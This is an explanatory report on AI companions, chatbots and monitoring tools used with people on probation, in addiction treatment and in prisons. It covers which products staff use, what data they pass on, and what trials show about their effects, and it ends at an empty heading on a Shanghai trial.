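# AI companions used to change the behavior of people under institutional supervision

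## Who is under institutional supervision, and what do AI companions do there?

An AI companion is a conversational program that a person uses repeatedly for support, coaching or company. Some follow a script and others run on a language model. Most people who use one chose it and can delete it when they like. But probation services, addiction programs and psychiatric services have begun to use companions with people under institutional supervision. This means that an institution can lawfully set conditions on them and penalize them if they break those conditions. The same product often collects data about the person and passes it to staff.

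A man on probation for a drug offense might have an app on his phone that his probation department requires. The app gives him a badge for a month of kept appointments, and points that he can trade for a gift card. It reminds him of counseling sessions. On days he can't predict, it notifies him to report for a drug test and logs that he received the notification. When he feels like using, he can open exercises on spotting his triggers and coping with them. His probation officer has a web page that covers the whole caseload and highlights anyone who missed a check-in or a test. All of these features appear in CJTEC's *Smartphone Applications for Community Supervision*, a guide for agencies from a testing consortium linked to the US Department of Justice, though few apps have the full set.

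A fitness app has badges and reminders too. The difference lies in what can happen to this man if he ignores his.

### Probation and parole

Probation is a sentence served in the community instead of in prison, and parole is supervision after release from prison. *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (Kaeble, 2026) reports that 3,681,900 American adults, or 1 in 73, were on probation or parole at the end of 2024. About 3.03 million were on probation. Among probationers whose offense was on record, a quarter had a drug offense as their most serious one, so the man with the app is fairly ordinary in this respect.

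People on supervision typically live under 18 to 29 conditions, according to *Electronic Monitoring Smartphone Apps* by Owens, Alem and colleagues. These include curfews, fees, and drug tests even for people whose convictions had nothing to do with drugs. A technical violation is a breach of a condition that would not be a crime for anyone else, such as missing an appointment.

The probation officer does not send anyone to prison. The officer reports the violation and may recommend a response, and a judge decides after a hearing. In the federal system the judge can usually continue the probation, lengthen it, change the conditions, or revoke it and pass a new sentence. For some violations there is much less choice. Under section 3565 of the federal criminal code, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a court must revoke probation and impose a term of imprisonment if the person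 refuses drug testing, or tests positive more than three times in a year. (Another section does tell judges to consider treatment as an alternative after a failed test.)

That rule reaches few people, since only about 11,300 of the 3 million probationers are in the federal system and the states have their own rules. But state prisons also admitted nearly 200,000 people for violating probation or parole in 2023, out of 497,000 admissions in all, and more than 110,000 of them had committed technical violations. These state prison figures come from CSG Justice Center's *Supervision Violations and Their Impact on Incarceration*, which draws on data from corrections departments in all 50 states. CSG Justice Center also found that on any given day that year, one in five people in state prison was there for a supervision violation.

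Kaeble's data on how supervision ends are consistent with this. Where the agency recorded the reason, 18% of exits from probation and 29% of exits from parole were to incarceration. The probation figure is uncertain because the reason is missing for 39% of probation exits.

The probation caseload in England and Wales was 241,119 on June 30, 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* statistics. Staff were preparing 79,237 of these people for release from prison, and the other roughly 162,000 were in the community. Probation staff can take someone in the community back to court for breaching an order, or start the process of recalling a released prisoner.

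### Addiction treatment

The criminal justice system made about a quarter of the referrals to American addiction treatment services in 2024, when the services recorded about 1.6 million admissions. These figures come secondhand from NORML's *Federal Report* (2026), a news item by a group that campaigns for legal cannabis. The original source is SAMHSA's *Treatment Episode Data Set (TEDS) 2024* (2026), the federal government's annual report on admissions. NORML writes of 1.6 million Americans, but the Addiction Policy Forum points out that the dataset counts episodes of treatment, and one person can have several in a year. This suggests around 400,000 admissions through the justice system, and a smaller number of people.

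Judges in some states let defendants choose treatment over jail. In a drug court, the judge also oversees the treatment and holds regular hearings on the person's progress. The Office of Justice Programs counts about 4,000 drug treatment courts in the United States, including 1,870 for adults and others for groups such as veterans, families and juveniles. Someone who completes the program can have the charge dismissed. According to the Missouri Sheriffs' Association's *What Is a Drug Court?*, those who fail return to ordinary prosecution.

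Clinics can also impose their own sanctions, even on patients with no court case. A methadone program can take away a patient's take-home doses, which means daily trips to the clinic again, or discharge the patient.

Monitoring of drinking and drug use can affect parental rights as well as imprisonment. Owens and colleagues describe a father whom a juvenile court ordered to take five breath tests a day, at random times, with a breathalyzer linked to his phone. If he did not submit a test within 30 minutes of an alert, the court assumed he had been drinking. In about a year, he failed to complete 993 tests out of 2,317 check-ins, and an appeals court found that this supported ending his parental rights. The court could hardly have imposed this condition without remote testing, because five trips a day to a testing site would have been close to impossible.

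### Psychiatric care

Unlike people on probation, people can be placed in compulsory psychiatric care without having broken any law. Clinicians or courts can detain those whose mental disorder puts them or others at risk. NHS England recorded a little over 50,000 new detentions a year in England in the early 2020s, but the true number is higher because some providers send no data. The United States has no comparable national count.

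On the ward, staff decide when a patient may go out and have a large say in when the patient goes home. Within legal limits, they may also medicate a patient who refuses. Some of this power continues after discharge. In England and Wales, a community treatment order lets a clinician set conditions on a patient's life outside the hospital and recall the patient for up to 72 hours, during which the clinician can restore the full detention. In New York, courts can order outpatient treatment, and a doctor can have a patient who stops complying brought to a hospital for examination.

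Refusing treatment is not an offense in either place, and no rule sets how many missed doses lead to hospital admission. The decision depends on a clinician's judgment of risk. Almost anything a patient types into the software or a phone records, including a bad night's sleep, could influence that judgment. The man on probation, by contrast, knows that a missed test counts against him.

### Who chooses the software

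A consumer companion involves two parties, the user and the company that provides it. The company's interests, such as keeping subscribers, may differ from the user's, but the user can stop using it. Under supervision there is a third party, the institution, which buys the tool and decides what it is for. The vendor runs the tool and stores the data, and the supervised person uses it.

CJTEC advises agencies to decide first whether the app is meant to support people or to check that they comply, because that determines which functions the agency needs. Screens and permissions then depend on the requirements of the court and the agency. According to CJTEC, the app can also be the sanction. A person who is doing well on an ankle monitor might move down to a phone app, while a person who had no location tracking but broke the rules might get the same app as a penalty.

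Owens and colleagues examined 16 Android monitoring apps in 2021 and concluded that their makers build them for the carceral system rather than the people using them. The researchers openly criticize these products, but their conclusion about who the customer is seems hard to dispute. People on monitoring apps often owe the company regular fees, even though they are not its customers. The researchers also read all 257 reviews of the apps in Google's store, many of which complained about malfunctions and loud alerts at work or in church. Unlike ordinary dissatisfied consumers, most of these reviewers had to keep the app.

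The agency's goals and the person's can still overlap a good deal. The man in the example and his officer presumably both want him to stay out of prison. One vendor, Uptrust, leaves out location tracking because it sees its product as support. But the agency decides how far the overlap goes, and the man's only way to object may be to refuse the app and face whatever consequences follow.

### Scripts, language models and monitoring agents

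A scripted chatbot follows rules that someone wrote in advance. A Louisiana probation department launched a very simple one during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it was struggling to keep up with more than 500 people on probation for substance abuse. According to CJTTEC's *Chatbots in the Criminal Justice System*, the program texted each person once a week to ask, "Are you ok?" The person answered yes or no. If the answer was no, the program sent back a phone number to call and notified the probation officer. The developers had it running in three weeks.

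CJTTEC places rule-based programs like this on the lowest of three levels. Programs on the next level can interpret a question in the user's own words, and those on the highest also learn from past conversations. The scheme dates from around 2021, before language-model chatbots came into general use, and does not fit them very well. These chatbots compose each reply afresh, so they can respond to almost anything a person writes. The operator, which under supervision is the vendor or the institution, steers the chatbot with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. The institution's goal can therefore shape every reply without appearing on the screen. A clinician can read a rule-based program's whole script before any patient does, but can only test a language model on sample conversations, which may not resemble the real ones.

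Monitoring agents are programs that collect data about a person, such as location, messages, voice, mood or movement, and flag or report it to staff. They may not converse with the person at all. In *Tapping Into Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, hoped that a wearable device would track a person's stress and that software would alert the supervising officer when the person seemed to be in a risky situation. The agency funded a team at Purdue University to build a phone and wearable system with a county corrections department in Indiana and test it in a randomized trial with 250 people.

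A real product can belong to more than one of these kinds. The Louisiana program used a single text message to act as both a chatbot for the person on probation and a monitoring agent for the officer. The National Institute of Justice also wanted software that would notify the officer and at the same time encourage the person to leave a risky place or do a therapy exercise.

### The methods they borrow

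What these programs do to change behavior mostly comes from counseling and addiction medicine, and is older than the software.

Motivational interviewing is a way of counseling people who are unsure about changing their behavior. The counselor asks open questions ("What would you like to be different a year from now?") and reflects the answers back, so that people voice their own reasons for changing rather than hear the counselor argue for it. The method depends on candor. A counselor can use a man's admission that part of him does not want to quit drugs, but a probation officer who reads it might treat it as grounds for another drug test.

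Cognitive behavioral therapy works on the links between situations, thoughts and actions. A person learns to notice what sets off a craving (payday, a certain street), question the thought that follows, and practice doing something else. Much of this consists of structured exercises, which are comparatively easy to put in an app. CJTEC mentions supervision apps that already include such exercises for drug use.

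Contingency management gives rewards for verified behavior. A clinic might give a voucher for each drug-free test, raise its value with each consecutive clean test, and reset it after a positive one. The points and gift cards in supervision apps resemble this, but a badge for opening the app would not qualify, because opening an app doesn't show that the person has done anything worth rewarding. In a clinic using this method, the worst consequence of a positive test is a lost voucher. If the result also goes to a court, the person can lose much more, so the treatment no longer works by reward alone.

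Reminders are the simplest method. CJTEC cites a study in Arkansas in which people on supervision who got a text the day before an appointment had 29% fewer no-shows. More broadly, a nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding anything, for example by changing the default. Colorado's legislature did this with text reminders for court dates. It began with an opt-in program, then voted in 2022 to enroll everyone who did not opt out.

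It is hard to object to texting a man on probation a reminder of his hearing, since he does not want to miss it and the text contains nothing he would not want to know. A program that talks with him every night about his cravings, follows instructions he cannot see, and lets his officer read the results is a harder case, even if it works and uses the gentlest of these methods. He could stop using a consumer app that did this, but here he may risk his liberty by stopping. The question is where support ends for someone who cannot freely leave.

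## Which systems are in use, and what do they pass to staff?

In *The Good-Enough Therapy Bot?*, an October 2026 brief from the Center for Justice Innovation, Julian Adler writes that people now encounter chatbots and digital coaches at most points in the justice system, whether on a prison tablet or through a probation app. For Adler, a key question is whether the person using one knows who else is listening. It is often hard to find out who is listening, because vendors describe at length what their products do for officers but seldom list who can open which record. Vendors also announce plans, pilots and finished products in similar terms, so it takes some care to work out which systems are in use.

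### PARCA, a coaching app for probation and reentry

The Probation/Parole and Reentry Coach App, or PARCA, is easier to examine than most because its designers published an account of how they built it. It has a phone app for the client and a web portal for staff. (Reentry is the return to ordinary life after prison or jail.) *Design and Evaluation of the Probation/Parole and Reentry Coach App (PARCA)*, by Zhang, Tulu and colleagues, describes tests of successive versions in 2020 and 2021 with people in Massachusetts and New Hampshire who had a drug problem and had recently left custody. The chief executive of Q2i, the company behind the app, and Faye Taxman, who now leads the app's federally funded trial, are co-authors.

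The client starts by choosing three goals for the coming month. The app recommends drug treatment, a job and housing, but the client can choose others. Each goal has small steps, and each step lists local organizations that might help, with a map link and a phone number to tap. If none fits, the client can send staff a request for something else. The app also shows appointments and the case plan, which is the agency's plan for the client's supervision and treatment. The client can write about the day in a daily log and decide whether staff can read it. The app uses the style of motivational interviewing throughout.

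An early prototype opened with a risk assessment questionnaire like those justice agencies use to decide whom to prioritize. One focus group found the questions offensive and irrelevant, and the next skipped them entirely, so the team removed the questionnaire. The researchers also asked whether people would like a chatbot to answer their requests for help, and many preferred a person. The resulting version therefore had no chatbot. It was closer to a to-do list with a message service, and a member of staff wrote the replies.

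Seven people then used the app for two weeks. After a guided first session, they gave it an average usability score of 97 out of 100. But they logged in only 51 times in total over the two weeks, or about once every two days each. Two people wrote all 20 journal entries, two completed a total of four steps, and two never returned to the app. PARCA was probably easy to use, but several people seem to have had little reason to use it.

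Points may be meant to fix this. Zhang and colleagues did not list them among the app's features, but they appear in the registration of the current trial. According to Veeva's *PARCA (a Digital Tool) to Improve Justice and Health*, the app gives clients incentives to achieve their goals, and officers can see how many points each client has. In a 2026 press release, *Exploring AI-Driven Approaches to Modernizing Probation and Parole in APPA’s Perspectives*, Q2i describes automatic rewards for attending treatment, completing goals, reaching milestones at work and checking in consistently, which it presents as contingency management. An app can verify a check-in by itself, but somebody has to confirm that a client went to treatment, and Q2i does not explain who does this or what the points buy.

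### What the officer sees, and what the AI does

In the 2022 design, staff could see which goals a client had chosen and which steps were complete. They could upload and change the case plan, schedule appointments and send messages, but could read the journal only if the client had shared it. Most people in the field test were willing to share their goals and progress with a case manager, though participants in the earlier focus groups had asked for control over what they shared. Justice staff from several states liked the app, but some worried about confidentiality when an outside company's platform holds the information.

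CJTEC explains that officers and clients using supervision apps typically connect to the same cloud database, so only a setting keeps a client's journal private. The entries may still be on the company's server, and the agency or a court could later ask to have that setting changed.

Q2i now calls PARCA "AI-enabled." According to its 2026 press releases, the AI turns case plans and risk assessments into goals for the client and manages the incentives. Q2i says the AI also analyzes the client's engagement with the program, supervision milestones, and "contextual signals" so that officers can spot emerging risks and step in earlier. Q2i does not specify what the contextual signals are or what kind of model does the analysis. It says the tool supports officers and does not replace them.

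If the description is accurate, the app has changed how it sets clients' goals. The prototype's testers refused to fill in a risk questionnaire and chose their own goals. The 2026 version derives goals from a risk assessment the agency already holds, though clients may still be able to pick among them. When two of the seven testers never returned, the researchers learned something about the app, but an officer who sees the same pattern on a dashboard today might treat it as an early warning about the client.

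Jenkins (2026), a former probation chief, reports in *How AI Influences Community Supervision Practices* that alerts and compliance summaries routinely end up in case notes, violation reports and recommendations to revoke probation. The alerts often come with little context. Agencies tend to set the alert thresholds when they install the system and may seldom review them afterward.

### PARCA in Travis County

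Travis County, Texas, which includes most of Austin, uses PARCA with people on probation for domestic violence, according to a January press release from Q2i (EIN Presswire, 2026). Dawn Tannous, the county's probation division director, says in the release that these clients often resist attending programs about abusive behavior at first, and that officers find the app's incentives help clients overcome that resistance.

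Q2i claims that early observations of its own app in Austin show better attendance, stronger engagement at the start of supervision and more consistent compliance. It gives no figures and no comparison with similar clients who did not have the app. People on probation already have a strong reason to attend a court-ordered program, so attendance could be good, or could improve, even if the points had no effect.

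It is also unclear whether a client in Travis County can refuse the app. Q2i describes the project as part of Taxman's wider research effort, and according to Power, a website that matches patients with clinical trials, participants in the PARCA trial should be willing to use the app. But that trial recruits people on supervision who report drug use, so someone on probation for domestic violence might not be in it. Q2i does not say what happens to a client who doesn't want to install the app.

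### A phone that watches for risky behavior

Researchers at Purdue University built a more ambitious phone and wearable system, funded by the National Institute of Justice, and described it in much more detail. *Specialized Smartphones Could Keep Released Persons on Track for Successful Reentry* (Green and Rigano, 2020) sets out the original idea. The phone could alert the supervision office when someone was in a crime hot spot or at a place associated with a high-risk person. A wearable device might measure blood pressure, body temperature and the stress hormone cortisol. Volunteers would be people at moderate or high risk of reoffending who had left custody within the past 30 days.

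The project, funded by a grant of almost $2 million, ended in December 2023. *AI Enabled Community Supervision for Criminal Justice Services* (Rogers, 2024) describes what the team built. The phone tracked the participant by GPS and gave a warning when he came close to a place that was off limits. He earned points if he kept to his restrictions for a whole week. A smartwatch monitored his heart rate and other vital signs to detect acute stress, and the software could also use these readings to decide whether he had completed a task. For example, someone working on "healthy thinking patterns" was supposed to earn credit when his heart rate and blood pressure indicated lower stress, though both can change for many other reasons, such as drinking coffee or climbing stairs. Points upgraded a picture of a house, a yard and a car, and overall progress unlocked a series of prizes.

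The case manager's dashboard showed active alerts in bright red, a map of each participant's location and the forbidden zones, and charts of screen time, stress scores, heart rate and the number of violations over time. The system periodically deleted the location and health logs after using them to score tasks, because Rogers considered keeping them a privacy risk.

The chatbot was much less sophisticated than the tracking. It displayed prepared text and questions, stored whatever the participant typed and moved on, even if the answer was gibberish. The team developed a version that used AI to check whether an answer was on topic, and a program meant to recognize places such as supermarkets and railway stations from background noise, but put neither into the app. Participants mostly got GPS, sensors, rules and points, although the project's title described the supervision as AI-enabled.

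Thirty-five people used the system, compared with the 250 in the original trial plan. After consulting the institute's research ethics office, the team collected no browsing history and allowed only researchers, acting as case managers, to open the dashboard. This protected the participants, since nobody who saw a red alert had any power over them, but it meant the pilot could not show how a real officer would react to one. The study protocol also ruled out any analysis of reoffending. The pilot could therefore establish little beyond whether the technology worked, and Rogers reports that it did, "essentially flawlessly."

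### Journals and check-ins

Staff can also monitor people through what they write about themselves. The Change Companies sells a platform called Atlas, on which people in prison or on supervision answer open-ended questions in a guided journal. According to the company's *What if you could see someone changing?*, Atlas already uses AI to write a summary of each person's progress. The summary lists strengths, areas of concern, and recommended topics for staff to raise at the next meeting.

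At a probation conference in early 2026, the company proposed also having AI search the journals for signs of desistance, the gradual process by which people stop offending. The AI would look for four kinds of sign: people behaving differently, such as by walking away from an argument; starting to describe themselves as someone who has come through a bad past with a purpose; making specific plans and believing they can carry them out; and building better relationships and becoming more concerned about others. The company calls this "precision desistance," by analogy with cancer treatments matched to a patient's genes. It has tried the idea on anonymized journal entries, but acknowledges that it still needs to compare the results with how people behave and check their accuracy across different populations.

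In one of these entries, the writer had a hearing coming up for a major infraction and wanted to explain their side clearly and take the punishment without crying or yelling. The Change Companies counts this as a hopeful sign because the person is setting a goal, but a less sympathetic reader might mainly notice the infraction and the yelling. The company insists that nobody should use these insights to decide on sentences, release or whether someone has completed a case plan, which seems like the right rule. However, the summaries go to staff, some of whom advise on those decisions, and the company does not describe anything in the software that would prevent them from using what they have read.

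A University of Cincinnati project would replace the journal with a conversation. In the university's *UC-developed chatbot to help supervision officers, parolees*, project leader Murat Ozer describes a chatbot for people on parole in Ohio. The team planned to train it on videos of how supervision officers should respond in different situations. It would be available at any hour for scheduled check-ins and casual conversations. After some small talk, it would ask screening questions and use the answers to work out what the client needed. It would also look for risky behavior and signs of poor mental health, and could alert a 24-hour center if, for example, someone was suicidal.

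Ozer expected the chatbot to appeal to clients who were shy or did not want to tell their officer something. "It's going to be like their friend," he said. Two of his colleagues were working on AI to detect when a client was being deceptive. These aims conflict, because a client who confides in the chatbot to avoid the officer would be talking to software that can alert the officer and might also be assessing whether the client is lying. The plan is evidence of what the designers wanted rather than of a deployment. It dates from about 2023, when the team hoped for a statewide release the following year.

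### Companions in prisons and jails

ViaPath Technologies, one of the main companies providing phone calls and tablets in American prisons, launched a career guidance chatbot called ViaChat in February 2026. Users describe their hobbies, education and past jobs, and it suggests careers and offers encouragement. BriefGlance's *AI for a Second Chance* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement, reports that ViaChat is free for both prisoners and facilities. During a pilot at a Kentucky jail with 640 residents, people held about 1,000 sessions a day. If the company's figure is right, that averages more than one and a half per resident, though a smaller group could account for most of them. The jailer praised ViaChat for supporting residents' "emotional well-being" without adding to his staff's workload, so people may well be talking to it about more than careers.

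ViaChat starts each session without memory of earlier ones. ViaPath presents this as a safeguard, but the company keeps logs of all sessions for "quality assurance and ongoing improvement." BriefGlance does not report whether jail staff can read the logs. Use seems to be voluntary.

CJ Jones built Nova, a language-model chatbot in Missouri, so that his father, who has been in prison since Jones was one year old, could look things up without calling his son each time. In The Marshall Project's *My Dad Is in Prison* (2026), Jones explains that his father added Nova as a contact on his tablet, as he would a person, and that it answers his messages. People can also talk to it by phone. The tablet contact can't show pictures, so Nova describes them, as Jones used to do on the phone. Jones has since turned Nova into a for-profit company, Beyond Bars AI.

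Jeshua Noel, who is incarcerated in Missouri, tried the phone version and wrote about it for the Prison Journalism Project. Callers get ten free minutes with Nova a month but still pay for the phone call. For $25 a month, someone outside can sponsor an account with 60 minutes, unlimited messages and a "family dashboard." Noel does not describe what the dashboard shows. His roommate, who was about to go home, asked about jobs and the cost of living in Kansas City and planned to call back for a practice interview. Noel asked for advice about hiding his feelings from other people. He found the answer generic but helpful, and he most valued being able to talk the problem through without anyone judging him. He then asked about bankruptcy, but his minutes ran out in the middle of Nova's reply.

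Noel turned to Nova partly because "there are no secrets in the joint." Nova runs on the phone and messaging systems of Securus, another large prison telecom company, which records prisoners' calls, so his conversation was probably recorded too. He called voluntarily, and neither he nor Jones mentions prison staff receiving anything from Nova itself, so the privacy risk comes from Securus's recordings. Nova also depends on the prison keeping its contract with Securus. Scott (2026) reported in November, in *Why Missouri’s Switch in Prison Tablet Companies Worries Users*, that Missouri is changing tablet companies and that people there already fear losing what they have stored on their devices.

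Sharma, Monteiro and DeVries (2026) presented a third companion, Hapi, in their April talk *Human-Led Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Corrections*. They described it as a generative AI companion for discharge planning, life after release and mental health. The talk's public listing does not identify a facility that uses Hapi or specify who can read the conversations. Access matters because a companion that covers both mental health and discharge planning could collect very sensitive information.

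### AI that analyzes calls and messages

The companies that carry prisoners' calls and messages are also building monitoring agents to analyze them. The Marshall Project (2025) reported in August that prisons and jails were looking to add AI to their phone surveillance, for example to transcribe calls. Securus had started building such tools two years earlier. According to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, the company developed one model from seven years of calls in Texas prisons and has been piloting a broader one at places it will not name. The software can analyze texts, emails and live calls, and it flags suspicious ones for a person to review. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, told *MIT Technology Review* that it could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated," a remark Scripps News also reported. Neither account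 gives figures on how often the flags are correct.

People in prison can avoid this analysis only by not calling, and a call is often their only way to talk to their families. They know that Securus records them, but they probably don't know that it may train AI on the recordings. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prison rights group Worth Rises, complained that the company charges people while it collects their data. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted for new price caps that would let phone companies pass the cost of monitoring on to prisoners, who may therefore end up paying for the analysis as well.

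ViaPath has a similar product. The company launched an AI tool for moderating messages in August 2025 (ViaPath Technologies, 2025). Nine days after the ViaChat launch, it introduced Insights in Command, which scans past messages between prisoners and people outside for signs of gang activity, escape plans, coded language and changes in behavior (ViaPath Technologies, 2026). Staff receive summaries and risk indicators. ViaPath delivered more than 700 million such messages in 2025. Facilities that already use its Command platform get the tool at no extra license cost, which could help it spread quickly.

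ViaPath sells staff Insights in Command, software for finding risks in prisoners' conversations. The company describes it as a tool for messages to outside contacts, and there is no indication that it analyzes conversations with ViaPath's chatbot, ViaChat. But ViaPath also stores those chatbot conversations, and a person using ViaChat has no obvious way to check that the software isn't used on them.

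### Probation in England and Wales

The Probation Service in England and Wales uses an AI tool that turns recorded interviews into structured draft notes for practitioners, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. The ministry considers the results in probation strong and is now piloting the tool in courts. The person under supervision still talks to a human, and the notes might be more accurate than what a busy officer remembers. But the tool also produces a fuller record of what the person said.

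The Ministry of Justice is also interested in chatbots, but for the general public rather than as companions for people on probation. Its *Justice Chatbots* lists possible uses such as explaining family law or the rules for prison visits, and puts the idea at the "scan" stage, where the ministry is still exploring what might work.

There is pressure to use more of these systems. McClory Tiarks (2026), in a paper on AI in the Probation Service, points out that cheaper and faster processes are especially appealing when courts have a backlog, prisons are crowded and probation is under strain. Pandian (2026), in *The UK's Sentencing Act Leaves the Door Open for Big Tech*, accuses ministers of courting technology companies to build a system of punishment outside prison.

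### The systems compared

The table lists systems in use or on the market first, then pilots, then plans or presentations. A vendor's launch of a product does not show how many facilities use it.

| System | Status | Setting | Support function | Monitoring function | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARCA | In use in Travis County; trial under way | Probation and reentry | Goals, local services, appointments, rewards | Tracks progress and engagement; warns of emerging risks | Officers see goals, progress and points; in the 2022 design, journals only if the client shares them |
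| Atlas | In use; desistance analysis only proposed | Prison and community supervision | Guided journaling | AI summaries of each person's progress | Staff see the summaries |
| ViaChat | Launched in 2026 after a pilot in one Kentucky jail | Prisons and jails | Career guidance and encouragement | Session logs | ViaPath; staff access unclear |
| Nova | In use in Missouri | Prisons with Securus phones and messaging | Information, advice, conversation | None known in Nova itself | Securus records calls; sponsors get a dashboard with unknown contents |
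| Insights in Command | Launched in 2026 | Prisons and jails | None for the prisoner | Scans messages for threats and changes in behavior | Facility staff |
| Probation interview notes | In use; court pilot under way | Probation in England and Wales | None directly for the client | Turns recorded interviews into draft notes | Practitioners |
| Securus call analysis | Pilot at undisclosed sites | Prisons and jails | None for the prisoner | Flags calls and messages that may involve crime | Human reviewers |
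| Purdue phone and smartwatch | Pilot with 35 people; project ended in 2023 | Community corrections in Indiana | Tasks, scripted chatbot, points | GPS, vital signs, stress, violations | Researchers only, during the pilot |
| University of Cincinnati chatbot | Plan from about 2023 | Parole in Ohio | Check-ins, motivation, resources | Screening, risk alerts, possible deception detection | Supervision officers or a 24-hour center would receive urgent alerts |
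| Hapi | Presented in 2026; deployment unclear | Release from custody | Discharge planning, reintegration, mental health | Unknown | Unknown |

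## Do apps and chatbots help people in addiction treatment or on probation?

Most of the evidence on digital coaching comes from addiction clinics, whose patients were often free to leave, and from a handful of trials with people under supervision. Little of it comes from the products that probation agencies now buy. The trials also used different measures of success. Many measured drug use or attendance at treatment, and very few measured reoffending. An app could easily improve attendance, which might satisfy a court, without changing how much anyone uses drugs.

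### Online lessons and prizes

The best-known program began as the Therapeutic Education System, or TES, a set of computer lessons on coping with cravings, refusing drugs and rebuilding work and family life. *Internet-Delivered Treatment for Substance Abuse* (Campbell, Nunes and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of TES with 507 people at ten American outpatient programs. For 12 weeks, half had the usual counseling, while the others replaced about two hours of it a week with the lessons and could win prizes for drug-free tests and finished lessons. The TES group was less likely to drop out, and its odds of abstinence at the end of treatment were about 60% higher.

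In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a version called reSET for problems with alcohol, cannabis, cocaine and other stimulants. This made it a digital therapeutic, meaning software that delivers a treatment itself and is tested as a medical product. In results that left out patients whose main problem was opioids, 40% of those with the program stayed abstinent, compared with 18% of those without it.

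The difference is large, but only one group could win prizes. Contingency management was already known to reduce drug use without software, so the trial cannot show how much the lessons contributed.

A trial of the opioid version is more informative. *Adding an Internet-Delivered Treatment to an Efficacious Treatment Package for Opioid Dependence* (Christensen, Landes and colleagues, 2014) studied 170 people taking buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. Everyone got rewards for drug-free tests, and one group also got the lessons. Over 12 weeks, that group averaged about ten more days of abstinence and was less likely to drop out. However, when the FDA cleared the product, reSET-O, in 2018, it said the analysis did not show reduced drug use, but did show that 82% of people with the lessons stayed in treatment for the 12 weeks, against 68% without them.

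The lessons probably help people stay in treatment, even when added to rewards, but their effect on drug use is less certain. People in court-ordered treatment already have a strong reason to stay, so the lessons might help them less.

Neither product did well commercially. Their maker, Pear Therapeutics, went bankrupt in 2023, and its chief executive blamed insurers for refusing to pay. PursueCare, an online addiction clinic, bought both.

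An app called A-CHESS put people leaving residential treatment for alcohol dependence in touch with a counselor and with each other, offered exercises, and could warn them when they came near a place where they used to drink. It did not pay them for abstinence. In *A Smartphone Application to Support Recovery From Alcoholism*, Gustafson, McTavish and colleagues (2014) gave it to about half of 349 patients for eight months and followed everyone for a year. The app group reported an average of 1.4 risky drinking days in the previous month, against 2.8 in the group with ordinary aftercare, and 52% against 40% reported consistent abstinence. These are self-reports from people who knew whether they had the app, so they may somewhat overstate its benefit. Still, the trial is good evidence that an app can help without prizes. CHESS Health later turned A-CHESS into a commercial app, Connections.

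### The same lessons in prison

Researchers also tested TES on prisoners. *Digital service delivery applications in corrections* (Ross, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in ten prisons in four US states that randomly assigned 249 people to TES and 245 to the prisons' standard drug program. People in the TES group were slightly more likely to finish and liked their program better. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ in self-reported reincarceration, crime, relapse or behavior that risks HIV infection.

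Lessons that only match standard treatment can still be useful, since a prison can presumably give them to more people than its counselors can see. But the clinic trial had found a clear advantage over standard treatment. Prisons kept their more intensive programs for people with severe problems, so the prisoners in the trial had only low to moderate drug or alcohol dependency and may have had less room to improve. Their standard treatment might also have been better than the clinics'.

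According to the same review, a British program called Breaking Free Online is the most intensively researched digital treatment for people in the justice system. It became available in UK prisons in 2016. In several studies, including one with 1,107 people at community addiction services, users had less severe dependence and better quality of life after the program than before it. In the prison study, the overall recovery score of the 85 people who had completed the program did not improve significantly, though some parts of the score did.

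The evidence for Breaking Free Online seems weaker than Ross and colleagues suggest when they call it robust, because the studies they describe compare people with how they were doing earlier. People usually enter treatment when things are going badly, and many would have improved somewhat without the program. Counting only those who finish also makes the results look better, since people the program isn't helping are more likely to quit.

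In Texas, 511 people in drug treatment and under community supervision took part in a trial of StaySafe, an app that takes the user step by step through decisions about drugs and sex that carry a risk of HIV or hepatitis. Those assigned to 12 weekly sessions gained more knowledge, confidence and motivation about avoiding HIV than those with the usual appointments, and they scored higher on rational decision-making. These scores don't measure whether they then took fewer risks.

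### Two computer sessions at the start of probation

The trial closest to the case of the man with the app in the first section tested a web program called MAPIT. Lerch, Walters and colleagues (2017, *Effectiveness of a computerized motivational intervention on treatment initiation and substance use*) recruited people in Baltimore and Dallas who had recently started probation and reported heavy drinking or any illegal drug use in the past 90 days. One group did two MAPIT sessions about four weeks apart. The program imitated motivational interviewing, repeating answers that favored change, and read its replies aloud in a synthetic voice. The first session covered completing probation, starting treatment and getting an HIV test, and the second covered goals, coping and social support. Another group had two similar sessions with a person, and a third had only the standard probation intake.

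After two months, the odds of having started treatment were 2.4 times as high in the MAPIT group as in the standard intake group. The published figures imply that roughly 20% of the MAPIT group and 11% of the standard group had started. Only about 48 people across all three groups had started treatment by then. At six months, the odds were 1.8 times as high, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

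Even the two-month result is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 1.06 to 5.47, so the true effect could be close to nothing or very large. The standard group happened to include more people whom a court had ordered into treatment, and people with stable housing or with work problems were more likely to miss the follow-up. The result was significant when Lerch and colleagues adjusted for these factors, but not when they adjusted only for the city. The adjustment is reasonable, but a finding that depends on it should be repeated before anyone bases a policy on it.

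MAPIT had no effect on drug or heavy alcohol use. That is a little surprising if more people really were in treatment. But the trial counted any two days of treatment, including self-help groups and religious services, and two days may have little effect.

The computer and the in-person sessions had similar estimated effects at two months (2.40 and 2.15 times the odds), so although the in-person result missed statistical significance, the trial doesn't show that the computer worked better than the counselor. The better argument for the computer is its price. A cost study that Ross and colleagues cite found that MAPIT cost 60% as much as the in-person sessions. Compared with standard intake, it cost $6.70 for each percentage point increase in the chance of starting treatment. If the gain is about nine points, that is about $60 a person, which is cheap if the effect is real.

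Participation in the trial was voluntary. The team found 783 eligible people and enrolled 360 of them, but later excluded 44 who turned out not to meet the criteria. Of those assigned to MAPIT, 70% completed both sessions. Follow-up was high, at 93% after two months and 90% after six. But the results apply to the people who agreed to join, fewer than half of those eligible. A department that made the program compulsory would mostly be adding people the trial has no data on, and they might well be less willing.

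MAPIT could also send people reminders of their goals by email or text. Those who chose to get the reminders set more goals and were more likely to attend treatment, but they were probably keener on treatment to begin with.

### The Shanghai trial

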